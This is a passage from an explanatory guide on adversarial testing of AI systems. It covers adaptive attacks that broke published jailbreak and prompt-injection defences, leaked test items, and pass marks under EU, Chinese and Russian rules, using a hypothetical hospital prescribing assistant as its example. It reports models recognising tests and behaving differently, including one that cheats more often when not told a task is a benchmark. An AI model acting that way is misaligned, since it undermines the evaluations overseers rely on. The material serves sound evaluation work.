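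Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the five signs don't cover every case. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) presents six automatic indicators that an attack has failed for technical reasons. These save work, but they can only detect the faults they were designed for.

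Adaptive attacks became standard practice, but the tests that used them were often still too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences that researchers had tested with such attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Developers had often reused an attack adapted to an older defence without changing it for their own.

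The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried, and they used only known tools. But no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Someone judging a test should therefore ask what the testers changed for this defence and what they tried without success, rather than rely on the label "adaptive". Carlini complains that later papers argued at length that their defences did more than obstruct the attack's calculations, and that they were wrong in every case.

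### Twelve defences for language models

Milad Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere repeated the exercise for language models in October 2025. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, appeared at USENIX Security in 2026. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They chose the kind of attack that seemed most likely to work against each defence and adapted it accordingly.

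| Type of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Filters that look for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
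| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

Fixed attacks succeeded far less often. On AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

The attack success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one on its developer's own benchmark. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automated judge are unlikely to explain the results.

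Attacks on the MELON defence succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge. Keeping the defence secret would not have been enough to protect it, and a tester who relied on that secrecy would have underestimated the risk.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants broke every one, while an automated search broke 69%. The comparison favours the participants, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. The result is still a good reason not to rely on automated attacks alone.

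Nasr and colleagues think the filters can block unsophisticated attacks, and recommend them as one part of a broader defence. The models behind these defences are now at least a year old, so the percentages may not apply to current products. But the original tests were flawed because they tried only known attacks, and a developer who does that with a new model in 2026 is making the same mistake.

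### Why language models are harder to test

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial research has become harder since it moved from classifiers to language models. For an image classifier, a failure is a wrong label, the attacker may change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, and programs find the worst inputs better than people do. Even in this simpler setting, a decade of work has not solved the problem.

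With a chatbot, the attacker can write anything, and people have to judge whether an answer is harmful. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. For example, if a user asks a model to repeat a harmful text word for word and it complies, the output is harmful, but the tester has learned nothing important. People still find the worst inputs more reliably than programs do. Companies update closed models without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

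The same argument appeared at ICML in 2026 under a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. That title goes too far if progress includes making successful attacks rarer, since Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack. They argue that this improves the average case, but that most models still produce harmful output under a good enough attack, and that rare successes matter more as models become more capable.

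They suggest working on narrow, well-defined problems, and the hospital's test is narrower and better defined than most tests of chatbots. Two pharmacists have agreed on the right verdicts, the software doesn't change during the test, and the threat model limits what each attacker can do.

### How large a budget to assume

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences worked at all, not how much computation it took to break them. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

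One reply is that no attacker has unlimited resources. A defence that stops a doctor with 20 messages may be worth having even if a research team can break it. Rando and colleagues discuss a similar view, that several layers of protection might make failures rare enough, but they worry that outsiders can't check this when systems are complex and their workings are kept secret.

It makes sense to state the attacker's budget and report results for several budgets. Carlini and colleagues want reasonable limits on the attacker, since no defence can withstand someone who may do anything. They add that hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps of a gradient attack but not 1,000, so a limit of 100 would only make the defence look stronger than it is.

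A budget should also allow for attacks copied from other people. If each message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, a doctor with 20 independent tries has about a 0.2% chance of success. But if someone else has already posted a working message online, the doctor needs only one try. So the hospital should let its imaginary doctor start with published attacks, including any written for the same model.

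### Test items that leak

A test is also weaker if the system has seen its questions. For a provocation test, this usually means the developer has trained the model on published attacks. The model may then refuse those wordings but still fail on others.

Leaks can happen by mistake. Anthropic first stated that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 on only the public training items of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. In a correction to the model's system card, it explained that it had also trained on the public test items. The published scores remained usable because they came from a separate set that it had not trained on.

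Agents can also come across answers during a test. Anthropic found that a group of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had solved 11 questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research, in unintended ways. When it blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Testers have to rerun the affected items to find out how much a leak changed the result.

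The imaginary hospital's test could also have a leak. The hospital trained the assistant on old pharmacy decisions and took the 200 base cases from last year's prescriptions, so some cases may be in both sets. The testers should compare the sets and replace any base cases that appear in both.

If the training data are secret, the tester can write new attacks of the same kind as the published ones. Suppose a system fails on 6 of 100 published attacks and 18 of 100 new ones. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in either direction less than 2% of the time, but the new attacks may be more effective. To check, the tester can run both sets on a model trained before the attacks were published. If that model does equally well on both, the more likely explanation is that the published attacks leaked into the newer system's training data.

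A test can also become less useful without leaking. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic classified a result on political influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between models.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it realizes it is being tested. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld full results from three families of extreme scenarios, involving blackmail, attempted murder and a false accusation of financial crime. Claude Haiku 4.5 had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, according to the system card that Willison (2025) quotes.

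By 2026, Anthropic was also looking inside its models for awareness of being tested. An investigating model reviews each test conversation using tools that read internal activity, and a judge then scores the conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tested model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The table gives the share of conversations that scored 6 or more, as collected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

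| Model | Conversations scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

As cheema points out, the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. These figures therefore don't show that 43% of the results are wrong.

Two earlier cards suggest that recognising a test has a fairly small effect on a model's behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising tests in Claude Opus 4.6, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Perhaps the model behaves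 worse when it thinks a situation is real. But asking whether a request is a test may also be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case suppressing that thought would make it worse at recognising misuse in real use too.

In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported a larger effect on a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% without it and 53% with it). This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The sentence may also have worked as a reminder to behave, so a control should add an equally long sentence that doesn't mention a test.

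A model may notice a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions is not enough. The hospital can replay last month's real questions on its test copy and compare the verdicts with those that doctors received. If the two sets of verdicts differ by more than repeated runs normally do, something about the test setting is affecting the assistant.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it suggests | Next check |
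|---|---|---|
| The success rate falls as the budget grows | A fault in the attack | Remove the limit for a few cases and find out why the attack still fails |
| The success rate is still rising at the largest budget | The tester stopped too early for a more patient attacker | Double the budget until the rate levels off, or report the rate at each budget |
| The attack also fails without the defence | The attack is too weak, or never reaches the model | Read the saved prompts and try the attack on a deliberately weakened system |
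| Black-box attacks find failures that white-box attacks miss | Hidden gradients, or a poor white-box attack | Compare the attacks case by case and adapt the white-box attack |
| All the attacks are older than the defence | The result covers only known attacks | Give skilled people full details of the defence and time to attack it |
| The system resists published attacks but not new ones | Training on the published items, or harder new ones | Run both sets on a model from before the publication date |
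| Almost every system gets the same extreme score | The test no longer distinguishes between systems | Write harder items |
| The judge finds almost no failures, and nobody has read the replies | The judge may be missing them | Have people label a sample |
| The model mentions a test, or changes its behaviour when told of one | The result may not apply to real use | Repeat matched tasks with and without the cue, and compare them with real use |

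## Setting pass marks and reporting results

Before running a strong test, the hospital should write down a pass mark, which is the highest failure rate at which it will let doctors use the assistant. It should also write down what it will do if the assistant falls short. Otherwise, managers who have already paid for the software will be tempted to accept whatever failure rate the test finds.

### From a failure rate to a number of patients

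A pass mark should depend on how much harm one failure does and how often people use the system. If the assistant fails on 1% of attacks, doctors who send it 10,000 queries a month will not necessarily get about 100 wrong answers, because attacks are not typical queries. Testers choose inputs that are likely to cause failures and may try each case 20 times, while most doctors ask a plain question once. Unsafe prescriptions also make up half of the hospital's test cases but only about 2% of prescriptions on the ward.

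A better estimate multiplies the number of queries of each kind by the failure rate for that kind. The table uses invented rates for the hospital and assumes that ten queries a month come from doctors who press for approval of an unsafe order. Each query covers one prescription and includes any follow-up messages.

| Kind of query | Queries a month | Failure rate | Wrong answers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
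| Plain question, safe prescription | 9,790 | 4% | 392 false alarms |
| Plain question, unsafe prescription | 200 | 6% | 12 missed dangers |
| Doctor pressing for approval of an unsafe order | 10 | 11% | 1 missed danger |

The attack has the highest failure rate but causes the fewest wrong answers. Ten queries is a guess, however, and the number could rise quickly if doctors shared a message that works. The hospital therefore needs separate pass marks for ordinary use and for attacks. For attacks, the damage one success can do matters more than the number of queries. A doctor who gets an unsafe order past the assistant endangers one patient, but a supplier's backdoor could endanger every patient whose record contains the trigger phrase.

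For ordinary use, the hospital can start from the harm it is willing to tolerate:

highest acceptable miss rate = tolerated cases of harm / (dangerous prescriptions × share of misses that nobody else catches)

The ward has 200 unsafe prescriptions a month, or 2,400 a year. Suppose 240 of them are life-threatening, and pharmacists catch nine in ten of those that the assistant misses. If the hospital tolerates one life-threatening prescription reaching a patient every two years, the assistant's highest acceptable miss rate for these prescriptions is 0.5 / (240 × 0.1), or about 2%. If pharmacists come to trust the assistant and catch only eight in ten, the limit falls to about 1%.

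This calculation is strict because it counts every missed danger against the assistant. Some doctors would have prescribed the drug even without the assistant, so an assistant that misses 6% of dangers may still make the ward safer than having none. The hospital should find out how many dangers its doctors miss now before it rejects the software.

The pass mark also determines how large the test has to be. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 2%, the hospital needs 149 life-threatening cases with no misses, or 236 with at most one. Its 100 unsafe cases probably include about ten life-threatening ones. A strict rule also rejects good systems. An assistant with a true miss rate of 1% would get through 149 cases without a miss only 22% of the time. Larger tests that allow a few misses reject good systems less often.

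A project need not end because the system misses its pass mark. *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, a case study by the testing company Advai published on a UK government website, describes using a system's points of failure to set limits on its use. The hospital could exclude the drugs on which the assistant did worst. It would then have to test the assistant on new cases involving the remaining drugs, since it may have done well on some of them by luck. Advai acknowledges that its testing is not exhaustive, and that the customer needs its own expertise to weigh the failures against the risk it is willing to accept.

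### The European Union's AI Act

*Article 15* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act doesn't give testers a number to aim for. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training) and inputs designed to cause mistakes, which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. The instructions for use must also state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

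Article 15 covers errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in another. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the same division in machine learning research. A provider who tests only with noisy data has therefore covered only part of the article.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, and the systems of providers that follow them will be presumed to comply. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. They missed the August 2025 deadline, and the Commission describes the work as ongoing. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted by then was a general overview of ways to assess neural networks.

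The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in June 2026, moved both main dates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also lists the unchanged dates for general-purpose models.

| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
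| High-risk products and safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models, if new | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

A prescribing assistant that counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment would probably fall under the 2028 date. A version already on the market by then can stay there without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. The Commission may limit Article 15 for products covered by safety laws that give equal protection, and must specify these cases by August 2027.

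*Article 55*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, already requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, and to conduct and document adversarial tests. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. According to the European Commission, this category affects only the small number of providers of the most advanced models.

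Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to match their tests to the abilities of likely attackers, for instance by adjusting computing time, tools and fine-tuning, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises. The Act sets no pass mark for risk. Instead, the code's safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) requires signatories to justify in a report to the AI Office why the remaining risks are acceptable.

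### China's question banks

China sets numerical pass marks. *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to age discrimination and breaches of privacy. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not mandatory, but it is meant to support the official registration of generative AI services that can shape public opinion.

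| What the assessor tests | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether outputs are free of all 31 risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for automated ones | At least 90% free of them |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

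Only the 90% mark is in the main requirements. The refusal rates and bank sizes come from an appendix of reference methods. The two refusal tests work well together because they catch a service that refuses everything.

The 90% mark is much weaker, because it is an average over very different risks. For medical information services, the 31 risks include content that grossly contradicts scientific knowledge, but a bank of 2,000 questions may contain as few as 20 on this risk. A service that got all 20 wrong would lose only one percentage point. The test method also doesn't require repeated attempts or follow-up messages, so a service could pass without being tested for how it responds to a persistent user.

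### Russia's testing method

Order No. 117 from Russia's regulator, the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), has applied since 1 March 2026. Two of its points deal with protecting AI models and their data, and with statistical criteria for unreliable answers and how to respond to them. FSTEC also approved a methodological document on 12 April 2026.

A consortium for AI security research has drawn on both for its testing method, which Basharin presents in *Методика тестирования безопасности систем ИИ* ("Method for testing the security of AI systems"). Basharin heads one of the consortium's working groups and is a director of a security company. The method has 117 requirements covering nine stages of a system's life, from collecting data to monitoring the system in use. About 25 are priorities, chosen because regulators demand them, a failure would be irreversible, or the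 threat is common. They include checks for data poisoning, prompt injection and jailbreaks.

Basharin estimates that software can do 70% to 80% of the checking and leaves the rest to experts. The presentation gives no numerical pass marks, so a tester would know what to examine but not how many failures to accept. Because it lists manipulated reference libraries and agents among the next additions, the hospital could complete the current checks without testing a forged leaflet.

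### Should pass marks be fixed?

An inspector can easily check whether a service meets a fixed pass mark. If a service gives 850 clean answers out of 1,000, it has missed a mark of 90%, and its provider can't argue afterwards that 85% was "appropriate". Even Tamponi and colleagues, who want standards to vary with context, warn that vague rules leave room for arbitrary choices and superficial compliance.

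A fixed pass mark makes two services comparable only if they are tested on the same questions. Under the Chinese standard, assessors can build their own question banks, so a service that scores 95% may have had easier questions than one that scores 92%.

Another problem with using the same questions for everyone is that developers can train their models on them. The Chinese standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. Its sections on question banks and model testing contain no instruction to keep the training questions out of the final test. Training may remove real weaknesses, but a better score on a retest that reuses the training questions is poor evidence that it did.

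Fixed questions also become outdated as attackers find new methods. The Chinese standard therefore requires question banks to be updated at least once a month, but this means a score from March can't be compared with one from June. An assessor can reduce this problem by running the old and new questions once on the same system to measure how much harder the new ones are.

Tamponi and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that robustness means nothing until someone specifies which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which changes it has to withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They compare two neural networks that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested one, which detects kidney cancer, against six kinds of attack at three strengths each. They trained the other, which detects signs of tuberculosis, on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen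 and tested it on American ones. A rule that accuracy may fall by at most five points would be a quite different requirement for each network.

The example shows that one number can't work for both tests. It is a weaker reason to give each network only one of the tests, because someone could also tamper with an X-ray, and a kidney cancer detector also has to work in new hospitals. The researchers may have had different interests. If providers can decide which changes are relevant, some will leave out the ones their systems handle badly.

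Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for principles and terms, and more specific standards for each field. Standards bodies would also keep a repository of current methods that providers could contribute to. This would keep tests up to date, provided the standards bodies are willing to reject weak methods that suit the providers proposing them.

It is probably best for every field to follow the same procedure and measure the same error rates, but set its own limits. Biometric testing already works roughly this way, with an international standard for measuring errors and certifiers who decide how many to allow. For prescribing assistants, pharmacists and patients' representatives could agree on a limit for each level of harm and review these limits every year.

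### What a report has to contain

Readers can't judge a failure rate unless they know how the testers got it. This is how the imaginary hospital might report its test with persistent doctors:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target version | The assistant as installed on a stated date, with a fingerprint of the model file, the settings, the hidden instructions and the edition of the drug guide |
| Threat model | A doctor who wants approval for an unsafe order, and who sees the replies but not the hidden instructions |
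| Budget | 20 messages per case, starting with published attacks; 40 messages found no further failures |
| Counting rule | A case counts once if any reply meets the written criterion for a missed danger |
| Judge accuracy | Pharmacists read every reply that the model judge flagged, and found 1 missed failure in a random sample of 100 others |
| Result | 11 of 100 cases, with a 95% interval from 6% to 19% |
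| Failures by type | 6 on the plain question, 4 after an appeal to a senior colleague, 1 after a misquoted record; 1 life-threatening, 3 serious, 7 minor |
| Not tested | Children, outpatients, cases on which the pharmacists disagreed, and the supplier's training data |

The extra entries show that more than half of the failures needed no provocation, so a better defence against pushy doctors would leave most of the problem in place. The entry on the judge means that the count of 11 may be too low. The test produced up to 2,000 replies, and if the judge missed one failure per hundred replies, there would be about 20 more, some of them possibly in cases that the hospital counted as passed.

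The report should also state the pass mark, when the hospital set it, how many earlier versions failed, and who ran the test. Under the EU's code, a provider that doesn't use an independent outside evaluator must justify this to the AI Office.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that external testers are less subject to commercial pressure but usually get only black-box access. It compares this to doing biology without a microscope and to asking a machine whether it is safe. The second comparison does not fit tests that record what a system does, but black-box tests do have trouble finding flaws such as hidden backdoors. The paper describes a compromise in which external testers can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. Any test report should state what access the testers had.

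### Disclosing attacks that work

A tester can publish all of this without including a working attack. Under the EU's code, the provider gives the AI Office the full report, apart from anything that national security law requires it to remove. If a public version is necessary, the provider leaves out details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The hospital can divide its findings the same way. It can send the exact messages to the assistant's developers and the model's supplier, warn other hospitals that use the same software, and publish only the strategies and success rates. It should also agree on a date for releasing more, because a supplier with no deadline may never fix the problem.

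Withholding attacks prevents outsiders from checking whether the reported successes were real or testing their own systems for the same weakness. The hospital can give the messages to a few independent testers who agree to keep them confidential. Secrecy achieves little if the attack is already circulating online. If a fix is impossible, for instance because thousands of people have downloaded the model's weights, users need a clear warning so that they can restrict how they use the model.

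### Retesting and secret items

When the developers report a fix, the tester repeats the attacks that worked, then tries new ones that use the same strategies, in case the fix blocks only the old wording. The tester also reruns the safe prescriptions to see whether the fix has caused more false alarms.

Other changes call for a new test. The European Commission's list of reasons to update a report under the code includes further training, access to new tools, a new use for the model, a serious incident or near miss, and better test methods. A provider that deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update must complete the new assessment before releasing the changed version. Providers of the most capable models must also update their reports at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Chinese standard requires providers to have a process for reassessing safety after important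 updates.

A hospital that keeps retesting a bad system may eventually approve it by luck. An assistant with a true miss rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of getting through 149 new cases without a miss. Over five such tests, its chance of passing at least once is about 22%. The hospital should report every attempt and require a larger test after a failure.

Reusing the same cases is worse, because the developers can fix the assistant's mistakes on those cases alone. The hospital can split its cases into an open set, which the developers may study, and a secret set, which decides whether the assistant passes. After a failure, the hospital tells the developers what kinds of mistake the assistant made but doesn't show them the secret cases. Even this gives away some information, so the hospital replaces part of the secret set after each round.

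Secret questions can leak through the test itself. If the hospital rented a model over the internet, the supplier would receive every question, and the hospital would need a contract that forbids training on them. The public also can't check secret questions for the flaws that have spoiled published ones. The hospital can have outside pharmacists review the set, and it can publish questions after retiring them. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the set before the test, to prove later that it didn't change the questions after seeing the answers.
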